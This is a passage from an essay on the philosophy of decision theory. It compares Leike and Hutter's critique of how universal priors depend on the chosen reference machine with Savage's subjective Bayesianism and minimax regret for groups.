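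One could try to exclude such machines as unnatural, for example by requiring that the chosen machine and some trusted reference machine can each imitate the other with a short extra program. Leike and Hutter reply that this "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine. The requirement also isn't very strict. In the 1% example, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the reference machine. The program that lets the reference machine imitate the dogmatic one has to include the policy, but it is still short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate each other, which failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

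Both regresses therefore end in a judgment, but the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If a planner leaves the true problem out of the class, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the method doesn't reveal the omission. A universal prior includes every computable environment, so evidence can in principle correct it, but only if the agent acts in ways that produce that evidence.

Savage chose the Bayesian regress. He wrote that his attitude had "changed materially" since his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*. At the time of the book, he had expected personal probabilities to better justify existing statistical practice, not to change it radically. In the interview *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), the decision theorist Howard Raiffa recalls the complaint that this approach brought psychology into science. Savage replied that he would rather build "on the shifting sands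 of subjective probabilities" than on a void.

That answers someone who claims to use no judgment at all. It is less effective against someone who admits that choosing a class takes judgment but prefers it because it takes less than choosing a prior. This difference is useful for groups, which were the subject of Savage's early argument for minimax regret. People who can't agree on weights can still list every problem that any of them takes seriously, though one member can then change everybody's choice by insisting on one more problem, as adding problem 3 changes the choice between A and B. A limit on that problem's probability would prevent this, but the group would have to agree on the limit.
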